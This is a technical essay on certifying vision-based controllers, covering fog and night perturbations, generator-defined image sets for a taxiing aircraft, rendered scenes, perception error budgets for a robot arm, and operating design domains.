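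The mixed-trained network shows the opposite disagreement. It drove cleanly in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it for either. The researchers found actual sequences of fog or darkness strengths that push the average too far, so loose bounds were not the reason. Each pose in these sequences has whichever strength moves the steering most in one direction. The poses are about 14 m apart, so in the darkness sequences the road would have to switch back and forth between daylight and darkness every few car lengths. This does not happen on a real night, although fog can be patchy.

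The refusals are therefore correct for the set the researchers chose, but that set fails the exclusion requirement. Limiting how much s may change from one pose to the next would remove most of the impossible nights and keep the patchy fog. Control engineers similarly limit how fast a disturbance can vary.

Ghalan and colleagues also emphasise that only ten strengths at each of 133 poses give 10^133 combinations, which they call impossible to drive or to sample. Nobody could drive them all, but the worst one is easy to find because the bias is an average of separate terms. A program can pick the worst strength at each pose independently, which takes 1,330 runs of the network. The proof is still useful because it covers all the strengths between those ten.

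The mixed-trained network received a certificate for low sun on the arterial, but in the test laps it strayed by up to 0.668 m, the entire budget. At night, where the verifier did not issue a certificate, it strayed by only 0.30 m. The certificate limits how far low sun moves the steering from the network's clear-weather steering, and in clear weather the network already strayed by up to 0.40 m.

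### Fog from a formula and fog from a blend

The strength s has no physical unit. The researchers first tried a formula that has one, the standard model of fog:

foggy value = clear value × e^(−βd) + fog brightness × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the fog density. At β = 0.03 per metre, objects 100 m away keep 5% of their contrast, so a buyer could read the limit as "visibility down to 100 m".

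The formula reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well on the part of the image that shows the road, with an R² of 0.848 (1 would be a perfect match). But the networks reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A certificate based on the formula would have described how the car steers in a kind of fog it never drives in. Formulas for night failed in the same way. Two foggy images can look alike and still produce different steering, which is also why pixel distance was a poor measure.

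Blending a clear frame with a foggy one matches the simulator exactly at both ends, but not in between. In an equal blend of a clear frame and one with fog at β = 0.03, an object 20 m away keeps 77% of its contrast, and one 100 m away keeps 52%. Real uniform fog that leaves 77% at 20 m would leave only 28% at 100 m. The blend therefore keeps almost twice as much contrast at 100 m, and a driver uses distant objects to judge the next bend.

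Blending a day image with a night image has a somewhat better physical basis, because light from different sources adds up. If pixel values were proportional to the light, an equal blend would show the road lit by the sun and headlights, each at half strength. But most cameras don't record light proportionally, and at dusk the sun also moves and shadows lengthen.

The method also has difficulty representing rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element and two frames therefore don't define the conditions between them. Real photographs are also hard to use. The researchers considered a collection that pairs street scenes in bad and clear weather, but the two photographs in each pair come from different drives, so blending them would also blend two camera positions and two sets of parked cars.

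### Combinations and unlisted changes

Real conditions often occur together. A car may drive through fog at night with a slightly twisted camera, and each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces. With 16 pieces per parameter, two parameters need 256 proofs for each photograph, and five need about a million. Combining parameters also weakens the certificates. Balunović and colleagues trained a network for rotations of up to 5° combined with small changes in size, brightness and contrast, but they certified only 34% of MNIST digits, far fewer than for the much larger rotations alone.

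Noise is a combination that no camera avoids. The images T(x, p) for one parameter form a thin curve through the space of all images, and a single dead pixel puts a recorded image outside it. An engineer can widen the curve by adding a small norm ball around each point:

for every p in P and every x′ with ‖x′ − T(x, p)‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

This brings back all 3 million dimensions. But the parameters cover the larger changes, so the ball only has to cover sensor noise, and a radius of a few brightness levels may be enough.

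The specification also starts from particular images. A certificate for a twisted picture of one mug doesn't cover a different mug, and the steering proofs cover only 133 places on one simulated road. At those places, they cover only the listed changes, such as fog and darkness. They don't cover a wet leaf on the lens, because no value of s produces it.

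## Image sets produced by simulators and generative models

Parametric perturbations start from a photograph and list the changes to it. An engineer can instead start from the scene and let a model of the camera produce the whole image. Let G be a function of the state s, such as an aircraft's position on a runway, and of hidden variables z, which stand for everything else that affects the picture. The admissible set is then every image that G can output:

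{G(s, z) : s in S, z in Z}

G can be a geometric formula, a graphics program or a neural network trained on photographs. Feeding its output into the network f gives one larger function, f(G(s, z)). The verifier starts from ranges for s and z, which together may contain only four numbers, and the pixels are an intermediate step. As with any set defined by a simulator, the right answer is part of s, so the circularity argument doesn't apply.

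### A taxiing aircraft with four inputs

Katz and colleagues used this idea for their taxiing aircraft, a Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing. They collected 10,000 views from one 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, at random positions up to 11 m from the centreline and headings up to 30° away from it. They then cropped each view, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 8 × 16 pixels.

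They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two hidden variables between −1 and 1. The hidden variables account for differences that position and heading don't capture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Most verifiers needed a simpler network, so the researchers trained a smaller one, with four layers of 256 neurons, to copy the generator's images. A small network trained directly against the discriminator did worse and seemed to produce only the gaps between the dashes, a common fault called mode collapse.

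The proof then went as follows:

1. The researchers divided the positions and the headings into 128 intervals each. This gave 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and half a degree across. A grid over the pixels would have needed 2^128 cells, or about 3.4 × 10^38, even with only two levels per pixel.
2. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the hidden variables. The network estimates the position p in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, and the aircraft steers by −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees.
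3. The equations of motion turned this range of steering angles into a range of next states, and a program marked every cell that the range touched.
4. The program repeated step 3 from the marked cells until the marked set stopped changing.

For example, suppose the images for one cell lead to position estimates between 1.6 and 2.4 m and a heading estimate of zero. The steering angle then lies between −1.2° and −1.8°, and the program has to allow for every angle in that range.

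The result is a closed-loop guarantee in metres and seconds. From any position on the runway, with a heading error of up to 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds, or 80 m of taxiing, and stays there. A separate attempt to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway was inconclusive for some states in which it is near the edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

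The proof is conservative in one respect, because the hidden variables can take new values at every step. It therefore covers runs in which the dashes appear and disappear in the worst possible order, and shows that the aircraft still reaches the centre.

The researchers chose the range of the hidden variables only after seeing their first results. Values near the ends of the range often gave faulty images, so they cut it from ±1 to ±0.8. The smaller square has 64% of the original area, so over a third of the hidden settings used in training are outside the guarantee. The cut is reasonable if no camera would record such faults, but it also makes the proof easier, and the method has no rule for where to stop. An engineer who needed a certificate could keep trimming the range until it excluded every image that prevented the proof.

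### The nearest image the generator can draw

Like any guarantee based on a simulator, this one holds only for images that the generator can output. Katz and colleagues therefore measure how much the generator leaves out. For each training image oᵢ, recorded in state sᵢ, they find the distance to the closest image that the generator can draw for that state:

dᵢ = min over z in Z of ‖oᵢ − G(sᵢ, z)‖₂

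Recall is the share of training images whose distance dᵢ to the nearest generated image is below a chosen limit. A verifier can compute each distance because it is a minimum over the generator's few inputs. A generator trained to copy a larger one had better recall than one with mode collapse, so recall can detect a bad generator. Restricting the generator's latent inputs to ±0.8 lowered recall only slightly.

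The check uses Euclidean distance, so it again relies on the pixel norm. In an image of 128 pixels, a distance of 1 could be a change of about 23 brightness levels in every pixel, or a change from white to black in one pixel. At this resolution, one pixel may cover a large part of a centreline dash. A generated image could therefore be close to the real one and still lack the mark the network uses to steer.

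Katz and colleagues also say that the generator is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so the certificate, read strictly, may cover none of the 10,000 views. An engineer could cover them all by adding a ball around every generated image, with a radius as large as the largest dᵢ, and proving the claim for the enlarged set. All 128 pixel values could then vary again, but only slightly. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with noise to later work.

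Recall also measures only coverage. A generator that could output every possible array would have perfect recall, but nobody could prove anything useful about it. Checking that a generator excludes unrealistic images requires judging whether each image it produces resembles something a camera would record. In the taxiing study, the researchers judged this by eye.

### Sensors described by geometry

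For some sensors, an exact formula can replace the trained generator. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) verifies a robot that steers by LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of many laser beams. If the robot moves 1 m straight towards a flat wall, a beam perpendicular to the wall gets 1 m shorter, and a beam 60° from the perpendicular gets 2 m shorter. For a fixed heading, every reading is linear in the robot's position as long as each beam keeps hitting the same wall.

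The robot's room can therefore be divided into regions where the formula is simple. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that these "imaging-adapted partitions" make the verification more manageable. One solver proposes which neurons are on and off, and a second checks whether that pattern is consistent with the network's weights, the robot's motion and the LiDAR geometry. The result is a set of starting states from which the robot never hits anything.

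The formula assumes an exact map of the room. It can ignore paint and shadows because they hardly affect distance measurements, though they do change the pixels of a photograph. Katz and colleagues say that an exact mapping from state to camera image often doesn't exist in complicated real scenes. Geometric camera models work better in structured settings, such as landing on a runway or keeping to a lane, according to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*.

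Yang and Ozay use images from the camera itself instead of modelling it. In their search for failures, the attacker replaces the true image with one taken from a slightly different state. The camera could record every image in this set, but the set does not include images with fog.

Yang and Ozay also prove that if moving the state by a distance d never changes the image by more than L × d, then every image taken within ε/L of the true state lies inside the norm ball of radius ε. In the earlier example of the black door and white wall, moving the edge by one pixel changes the image by 55, so a Euclidean ball of radius 1 allows a shift of only about a fiftieth of a pixel. They add that real cameras rarely satisfy the assumed bound, because an object that comes out from behind another can change the image abruptly.

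### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

Engineers can also build G from photographs of a real place. A Gaussian splat scene is a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a program fits to such photographs. To draw a view, the program projects the blobs onto the image, works out how strongly each one covers each pixel, and blends their colours from front to back. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps for a whole range of camera positions at once and obtains a lowest and a highest value for each colour of each pixel.

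When the camera's position is uncertain, the front-to-back order of the blobs may be uncertain too. If any of three blobs could be in front, a bound that treats each place in the order separately can count the same blob more than once, which makes the upper bound on the pixel's brightness too high. The researchers avoid this by comparing the blobs in pairs instead of sorting them. In an example with a red, a green and a blue blob, this lowered the upper bound on red from 0.653 to 0.575. The highest red value found by sampling was 0.574.

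The bounds are much looser for full scenes. In the table below, the gap is the average distance between a pixel's lowest and highest colours, and a gap of 1.73 would allow anything from black to white. Movements are in each scene's own units (for the bulldozer, 0.1 is 10 cm).

| Scene | Image size | Camera movement | Time | Proved gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 80 × 80 | 0.1 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
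| Pine trees | 72 × 72 | 2, along one axis | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Airport | 160 × 160 | 0.5 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Tree stump | 200 × 200 | 0.002 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Random sampling can miss the most extreme views, so the true gap is between the last two columns. For the airport, the proved gap is nine times the sampled one, and a network that has to be right for all colours within the proved bounds has to be right on many images that no camera position produces. Splitting the range of positions into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. An earlier method for scenes made of triangles gave tighter bounds for some of the larger movements, but it was slower (26 minutes compared with under two for one city scene) and could not handle rotation.

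A second paper by the same group, also called *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), connects the renderer to other networks, namely an image classifier, an object detector and a pose estimator. The classifier is certified if the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label. In one example, a camera circles an aircraft, and the method finds the range of viewing angles over which the classifier is guaranteed to recognise it. The paper reports that its bounds exceed those found by sampling by "up to 3%". If that is a maximum, the bounds are far tighter than those in the table.

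The guarantee applies to the rebuilt scene. In the second paper, each blob has the same colour from every direction, so the image set has no glare that moves across a wet surface as the camera moves. The set also keeps the lighting in the original photographs, unless the engineer adds a range of blob colours.

### Changes learned from pairs of images

When nobody can write down how a change works, a network can learn it from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, one clean and one changed. They train one network to summarise the change as a short list of numbers, z, and another, g, to apply it to a clean image x. The admissible set is

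{g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

This set is again a norm ball, but in the space of summaries rather than pixels. Using CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 kinds of severe blur, weather and digital damage, Wong and Kolter measured how far each damaged test image was from the nearest image in the set. The average was 0.005. If that is a mean squared error, their example of a distance, the typical difference is about 18 brightness levels per value. The check resembles the recall of Katz and colleagues and also relies on pixel distance, but it uses test images, which are better evidence than training images. Wong and Kolter also note that a large enough ordinary norm ball scores perfectly on this check because it contains every image.

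The radius ε has no physical unit, but a radius of 10.2 covers the summaries of three-quarters of the damaged images. Under an attack at that radius, a network trained on the learned set had 55.6% accuracy and an ordinary network had 10.1%. On clean photographs, their accuracies were 94.6% and 95.2%, respectively.

Wong and Kolter also learned changes in lighting from about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. The task was to label the material at each point of the image. At the largest radius, accuracy under attack was 27.1% after training on the photographs themselves and 35.4% after training against the worst lighting in the set. Such data take a lot of work to collect because someone has to photograph the same scene twice with only one condition changed, which is much harder for snow on a road than for a lamp in a room.

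### A generator without hidden variables

Hidden variables make a generator's images more varied, which is useful for making pictures but not for proofs. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* argues for removing them because they have no physical meaning. Nobody knows which values correspond to real images, and a range wide enough to be safe allows far more images than the camera produces. The paper's world model, a network that stands in for the camera, therefore produces exactly one 96 × 96-pixel image for each state.

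The researchers compared the new model with a GAN that had two hidden variables, using a braking car in the CARLA simulator and three simple control games. In the braking task, the car must stop within 3.5 m of the vehicle ahead without hitting it. From the same sets of starting states, the verifier's bounds on the car's safety margin were 1.83 m apart on average with the GAN and 0.48 m apart with the new model. In CartPole, a game in which a cart balances a pole, the bounds were 69 times closer together with the new model than with the GAN.

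The comparison favours the new model because the state completely determines the picture in the three games, so the GAN's hidden variables had nothing real to represent. On the runway, the same position and heading can occur with or without a dash in view, and the hidden variables could represent that difference. A model with one image per state would have to draw something in between, such as a faint dash, unless the engineer added the distance along the runway to the state. Removing the hidden variables therefore improves exclusion but can reduce coverage when the state omits something that affects the image.

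The researchers also tested whether pixel distance is a good measure of a generator. They trained one version of the model mainly to match the pixels that the controller relies on, and another to match the controller's actions as well. In MountainCar, a game about driving up a hill, the second version's images had a slightly higher mean squared error (0.0029 instead of 0.0023), so Euclidean recall would have favored the first version. But the average error in the controller's action was only 0.018 with the second version, compared with 0.248 with the first. The car's path differed from the path with real images by 0.07% of the state range with the second version and 3.05% with the first.

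The researchers point out that if training gives too much weight to matching actions, the model fits one particular controller rather than the camera. An engineer who retrained the controller would then need to check the model again, and perhaps retrain it too.

Proofs remain difficult even with so few inputs. With an 800-second limit, the best method left 8% of the starting states undecided for CartPole and 56% for the braking car. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the images rather than the equations of motion. The bounds still have to pass through 9,216 pixels to reach the controller.

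### Conditions missing from the data

High recall on training images shows that a generator can reproduce the images it learned from. High recall on new images from the same source would still be evidence only about that source, which in the taxiing study was 200 m of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to later work. Their "real" images also came from a flight simulator, so the recall does not measure how far the generated images are from what a camera on an actual wing would record.

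A condition missing from the image set may also cause many errors in a row. If a skid mark further down the runway looks like a piece of centreline, it will appear in consecutive images from every aircraft that taxis past. A proof that covers 99% of images does not account for this, because the remaining 1% may all come from the same few metres of runway and steer the aircraft in the same direction.

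Wong and Kolter tested their network on images with three kinds of damage that were absent from training. It labelled 89.9% of them correctly, compared with 68.1% for an ordinary network. This gain in average accuracy is encouraging, but it does not show that the learned set contains the new kinds of damage. If the set does not contain them, a certificate over it would not cover them.

The engineer can at least test the generator against any condition that someone has thought to record. For example, they can photograph the runway on a wet evening and compute the distance from each photograph to the nearest generated image. If the distances are large, they can add the photographs to the training data, train a new generator and repeat the proof. The new certificate would cover the wet-evening images that the new generator can produce, but the engineer would have to do the same work again for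 snow.

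## Stating the margin in the estimator's output

Retraining a generator for snow is necessary only if the guarantee has to describe images. The arm's controller receives positions in millimetres, not images. An engineer can treat the camera and the network as a single sensor and specify how large its error may be, just as a thermometer's maker specifies an error of ±0.5 °C.

### A budget of 20 millimetres

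Suppose the gripper is at a distance x from its target and the pose estimator reports x + e, where e is the perception error. The controller's spring term uses the reported position, and its damping term uses a speed sensor in the joint. The equation of the arm becomes

2x″ + 40x′ + 200(x + e) = F(t)

An error of 1 mm has the same effect as a push of 0.2 N, and a constant error moves the resting position by exactly its own size. A 1 N push uses 5 mm of the 20 mm clearance, which leaves 15 mm for a constant pose error. In general, the gripper stays clear of the mug if

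5F + e ≤ 20

with F in newtons and e in millimetres. A buyer who expects pushes of up to 3 N needs an estimator that is accurate to 5 mm. The margin has a unit again, as did the steering tolerance of 0.84° that Ghalan and colleagues derived from the width of a lane.

The 15 mm limit also covers errors that vary over time, because the arm's response to an error, like its response to a push, never changes sign. If the controller has no speed sensor and calculates speed from successive camera estimates, the response does change sign. The worst-case gain from error to displacement rises from 1 to 1.27, and the limit falls to 11.8 mm. The worst error in this case stays at one extreme and then jumps to the other, as might happen if the estimator confused the two edges of the mug.

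### A region around each training image

Someone still has to show that the error stays below 15 mm. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, propose a way to do this that never mentions pixel distance. (One of them is Benjamin Recht, whose interview with Beyer came up earlier.) They assume that the state x of the machine completely determines the image, z = q(x). Nobody needs to know the function q. If p is the estimator, the perception error is

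e(x) = p(q(x)) − Cx

where the matrix C picks out the part of the state that the camera measures, such as position without speed. The function e turns a few physical numbers into a few others.

They also assume that the error changes gradually. If x_d is the state at which the engineer took a training image, then for every state within a distance r of it,

‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖ ≤ S‖x − x_d‖

so the error at x is at most the error at the training point plus S times the distance from it. Suppose the error at the training point is 2 mm and S is 0.1, meaning that the error grows by at most 1 mm for every 10 mm of movement. The error then stays within 15 mm up to a distance of (15 − 2)/0.1 = 130 mm, provided that r is at least that large. The safe set is the union of these regions around all the training points. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, each region on a tabletop is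 a square 260 mm across, and 16 training images cover a square metre.

To estimate S, the engineer takes many more images around each training point and finds the steepest slope among them, Ŝ. The true slope could be steeper between the samples, so Dean and colleagues prove a correction:

S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ

Every state in the region is within ε of a sample, L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states, and the steepest slope occurs at least τ from the training point. With Ŝ = 0.08, ε = 2 mm, τ = 50 mm and L = 0.3, the bound is 0.095, just below the 0.1 used above. Its weakness is that the engineer has to assume L and τ, because a finite number of images can't establish either.

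A grid with this spacing needs (r/ε)^d samples around each training point, where d is the number of state variables. For r = 130 mm, that is 65^d:

- 4,225 images for a position on a table;
- 274,625 for a position in space;
- about 75 billion for a full pose, if we scale the angles to be comparable with distances.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, so a higher-resolution camera needs no extra samples. But at this spacing, six dimensions already require 75 billion samples, which is too many. Widening the spacing to 10 mm reduces the number to 4.8 million, but it also raises the bound on S to 0.156 and shrinks the region to 83 mm.

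### Keeping the arm where the estimator works

The error bound holds only while the arm stays near its training positions, and the arm stays there only while the errors are small. Dean and colleagues avoid going round in circles by combining two inequalities. Let d be the arm's greatest distance from the training positions, d₀ what that distance would be with perfect perception, G the worst-case gain from perception error to position, and R₀ the largest error at a training point. Then

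d ≤ d₀ + Ge and e ≤ Sd + R₀

and substituting the first into the second gives

e ≤ (Sd₀ + R₀)/(1 − SG)

as long as SG is below 1 and d stays within r. (The published formula leaves out the first S, which the derivation requires.) If the arm's target is a training position, a 1 N push gives d₀ = 5 mm. With G = 1, R₀ = 2 mm and S = 0.1, the error is at most 2.8 mm and the displacement at most 7.8 mm, which is comfortably inside the 20 mm clearance.

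This arm can fail when the condition on SG is violated. An estimator that reports "on target" wherever the gripper is has error −x, so S = 1 and SG = 1. The spring term then disappears from the equation, and a steady 1 N push makes the gripper drift at 25 mm a second until it hits something. Dean and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of systems, in which some error function with slope S destabilises the loop once G reaches 1/S.

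An engineer can reduce G by making the controller respond less strongly to the estimate, but the machine then follows its target less closely, and some machines allow only a small reduction. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) studies a cart that balances a pole using a camera that tracks one point on the pole. The best performance any controller can achieve depends on the height of that point, and the paper reports that learned controllers perform worse and need more data when the theoretical limits are tighter.

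Dean and colleagues tested their method in the CARLA driving simulator with dashboard images of 800 × 600 pixels. One estimator was a network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched each new image to a database of about 200. Controllers designed with the condition on SG kept the vehicle close to the route in the training images. Standard controllers let it drift from that route until the position estimates failed. The test supports the idea that the controller should keep the vehicle where the estimator works, though the researchers estimated the slopes from samples and didn't prove them.

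The method is limited by its assumption that the state determines the image. If someone switches on a lamp, the same gripper position produces a different image, and e(x) no longer has a single value. The lighting and background must therefore stay fixed or become part of the state. Dean and colleagues say that many of their results extend to random effects for which the estimator's response is bounded, such as pixel noise, gamma correction (a change in the brightness curve) and small obstructions. Larger effects need their own variables. Adding the sun's height, its direction and the density of fog, with 65 values each, would multiply the number of images by 274,625. For other changes, such as a tea towel left beside the mug, it isn't clear what the variables would be.

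The lamp causes another problem that more samples don't solve. The inequality for d works because the controller can move the gripper back towards a training position. The controller can't move the sun, so the training images have to cover the sun's whole range of positions in advance.

### From a pose limit to a verifier

Sampling leaves gaps between the images, which a verifier can close. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, set out to prove that a pose estimate stays within limits for every image in a continuous set. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, used overhead pictures of a parked airliner. A network finds 23 keypoints, which are chosen points on the aircraft whose positions on a 3D model are known. A geometric program then finds the pose that fits them best. The proof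 takes five steps:

1. The engineer sets the largest acceptable pose error. The basic limits were 10° about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 (presumably metres) along the three directions.
2. A linear approximation of the geometric program turns these limits into limits on the combined pixel errors of all the keypoints.
3. An optimiser gives each keypoint its own tolerance, because current verifiers can't handle tolerances that depend on each other.
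4. For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap, in which a high value marks a likely location. The program divides the heatmap into patches that match the tolerance, with one patch centred on the true keypoint. A tolerance of 3 pixels gives patches of 7 × 7.
5. The verifier treats each patch as a class, and has to prove that the patch with the true keypoint always has the highest average.

The last step has the same form as "the label stays 'mug'", so existing verifiers can handle it.

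The set contains every weighted average of a photograph and a few altered copies. The alterations were a pasted vehicle, person or other object, a 3 × 3 square of random pixels, a brightness change of up to two levels, and a contrast change of up to 1%. For example, an equal average of the photograph and a copy with a truck shows a transparent truck. The set does not include camera movement. The table gives the share of photographs certified for the smaller of two networks, which takes 64 × 64 pixel images. It counts only photographs whose pose estimate was acceptable before any change.

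| Change | Basic limits | Limits 1.5 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, up to 0.05% | 57.0% | 91.5% |
| Contrast, up to 1% | 56.0% | 87.4% |
| Brightness, up to 2 levels | 56.0% | 88.5% |
| Objects beside the aircraft (four copies) | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Objects overlapping the aircraft (four copies) | 28.0% | 50.4% |

The larger network has about 12 million parameters and takes images of 256 × 256 pixels. With the wider limits, Luo and colleagues certified it for 94% of photographs with random squares over the keypoints, taking an average of 26 minutes per photograph.

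In the first row of the table, a contrast change of 0.05% alters each value by at most an eighth of a level, yet the verifier cannot complete the proof for 43% of the photographs. Making the change 20 times larger raises that figure by only one percentage point. So the contrast change is very unlikely to be the cause, and I suspect the separate tolerances from step 3.

These tolerances can exclude most of the acceptable combinations of keypoint errors. Suppose two keypoints mark the ends of a wing. The estimated position depends on the average of their errors, which may be up to 4 pixels, and the estimated distance depends on the difference between their errors, which may be up to 2 pixels. Both points can shift by 4 pixels in the same direction without breaking either limit. But separate tolerances have to allow for shifts in opposite directions, so each point gets only 1 pixel, which excludes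 seven-eighths of the acceptable combinations. The loss is far greater with 23 keypoints. When Luo and colleagues sampled acceptable pose errors, only about 3 in 100,000 corresponded to keypoint errors within the separate tolerances. They conclude that a refusal from the verifier is no evidence either way about whether the estimator is robust.

A certificate doesn't quite prove that the pose stays within its limits either. Because step 2 is an approximation, about 0.1% of the extreme keypoint errors that the researchers sampled within the tolerances broke the pose limits. Shrinking the tolerances reduced this to 7 in a million, but cut the share of certified photographs from about 56% to 17%. The keypoint step also assumes that each heatmap has a single symmetrical peak, which the researchers checked only statistically.

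### A wrong label has no size

The budget for the arm works because pose errors vary continuously and can be measured in millimetres. If a pose estimate is wrong by 3 mm, the engineer can add those 3 mm to the displacement from a push. But when a classifier outputs "bowl" instead of "mug", the error has no size in millimetres to add. The slope bound fails too, because even an arbitrarily small movement across the boundary between two classes makes the label jump. The scores inside the network do change gradually, but they have no physical unit.

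A pose estimator's output can also jump, so the difference isn't absolute. If a heatmap has peaks at both wingtips, a slight change in the light can move the keypoint from one to the other, so no useful S exists there.

An engineer can measure classification errors by their consequences, which gives them a unit. For example, a car at 20 m/s that records 30 images a second travels 0.67 m between images, so it loses 10 m of braking distance if it misses an obstacle in 15 images in a row. The engineer can then set a limit on the lost distance. Alternatively, the engineer can measure how often the errors occur.

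Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, take the second option for a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the network detects it in each. Suppose there are 40 bins, and in one of them the network detects the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 images. For 95% confidence in all 40 intervals together, each interval needs 99.875% confidence, which puts the detection probability in this bin between roughly 86% and 93%. The probability also varies within a bin, because detection gets easier as the car approaches. If a fitted curve rises by 8 percentage points across the bin, the method widens the interval by 8 points at each end, to between 78% and 100%. A program then uses the intervals and the car's equations of motion to compute the lowest and highest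 probability of stopping in time.

Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 images in CARLA while driving towards a red Toyota Prius. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 m away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed 330 times. Their predicted range contained the measured safety rate for every bin width they tried, whereas an earlier method without confidence intervals never did. The guarantee depends on their assumption that the fitted curve is steep enough to capture the true change within a bin. They also assume that detections are independent of one another once the distance is known, but real misses come in runs, which cause crashes.

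In *Epistemically Aware Predictive Visuomotor Control*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2025) let the error bound on position estimates vary with the state. They fit a smooth function that lies above nearly all the errors in their data and is otherwise as low as possible. In one simulation, an overhead camera watches a car in a parking lot, and a black rectangle hides part of the view. The bound is large under the rectangle and small elsewhere, so the controller plans a path that keeps the car hidden for less time. In another simulation, the method steered a quadcopter between obstacles, while a controller that ignored the uncertainty during planning hit them.

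The fitted bound held for 98.8% of 500 new images in the parking lot, so the researchers call their certificates "conditioned on coverage". A plan has 30 steps, so if the exceptions were independent, about 30% of plans would include at least one error above the bound. An error slightly above the bound needn't cause a collision, but the proof no longer applies to that run.

### Accuracy in clear weather and in rain

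Most robots use a filter to combine each camera measurement with a prediction from their own motion. The filter sets how much weight the camera gets. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that, for this kind of filter, making the estimator more accurate conflicts with making it more robust.

Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 2 mm and the camera 1 mm, and the two errors are independent. If the camera gets weight K, the variance of the combined error is

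4(1 − K)² + RK²

where R is the variance of the camera's error, here 1. The best weight is 0.8, for a typical error of 0.89 mm. If rain raises the camera's typical error to 3 mm and nobody adjusts the filter, the combined error rises to 2.43 mm. A filter with a weight of 0.5 is slightly worse in clear weather, at 1.12 mm, but better in rain, at 1.80 mm. The variance grows by K² for each unit of R, so a filter that relies heavily on the camera suffers most when the camera gets worse.

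Al Makdah and colleagues prove that, among the best available linear filters with any number of state variables, a larger error under the expected noise always comes with a lower sensitivity to changes in that noise. They also tested six filters on perception errors recorded in CARLA in clear weather and in rain. The most accurate filter in clear weather deteriorated the most in rain.

The title is broader than the theorem, which covers average errors when the noise level changes. The theorem does not cover the worst image in a set, or whether a better network would also be more robust. The conflict also depends on the filter receiving no information about whether it is raining. A robot with a rain sensor could use a weight of 0.8 on dry days and a lower one on wet days.

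### The images behind the error bound

Every result in this section has the form "if the perception error is at most e, the machine is safe". The condition is still a claim about images, and it can't hold for all of them because a screen in front of the lens can make any estimator fail.

The question of which images to cover remains, and each study answers it differently. Dean and colleagues cover one scene in fixed light, seen from near the training positions. Luo and colleagues cover a set of blends around each of 200 photographs, and Cleaveland and colleagues cover the approach to one model of car in a simulator. In the slides *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (2023), Liu, who also worked on the keypoint study, contrasts robustness on "sampled panda images" with robustness on all panda images. Stating a bound in millimetres doesn't extend it from the sampled images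 to all images.

More careful controllers don't close it either, because they take the error bound as given. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) surveys several, including measurement-robust control barrier functions, which allow only commands that are safe for every state consistent with the estimate and its error bound. *VISION-SLS* (2026), which uses a fitted error bound like that of Leeman and colleagues, reports 100% safety on a small driving benchmark, compared with 93% for an earlier method. It says its guarantee holds "given a valid overbound".

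I still think stating the margin this way is worthwhile. A 15 mm limit on the estimator's error doesn't require a way to measure how far apart two images are. An engineer can test it by putting the mug in a measured position, photographing it under any light, and comparing the estimate with that position. A single error of 16 mm would refute the limit. If the largest error on a wet evening is 12 mm, the proof about the arm still holds.

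The controller receives only the estimate. If afternoon sun on the worktop pushes the error to 40 mm, the estimate still looks normal, and the arm will move into the mug.

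## Operating conditions, test scenarios and statistical claims

An engineer who can't make the arm safe in afternoon sun could put a warning in the manual: do not use the arm when the sun shines on the worktop. One could also give up "for every image" altogether, state where the machine may work, test it there many times and report how often it fails. Three kinds of statement could then replace the old one:

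- *Operating conditions* are a declared list of the places, weather, lighting and uses for which the machine is meant. For the arm, the list might be indoor kitchens, light between 200 and 1,000 lux, no direct sun on the worktop, and a clean lens.
- *Test scenarios* describe situations in which some details are fixed and others are random, such as an upright mug anywhere within 30 cm of the rack, under one to four lamps.
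- *A failure rate* is a claim about a probability distribution, such as "in kitchens like those in our survey, the arm knocks over fewer than 3 mugs in 10,000".

### Declaring where a machine may work

The car industry calls the list of operating conditions an operational design domain. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a shared vocabulary for writing one and sorts the entries into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions, and moving things, including the vehicle itself. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency similarly asks applicants to define the operating conditions, show that their data cover them, and monitor in service whether the system is still within them.

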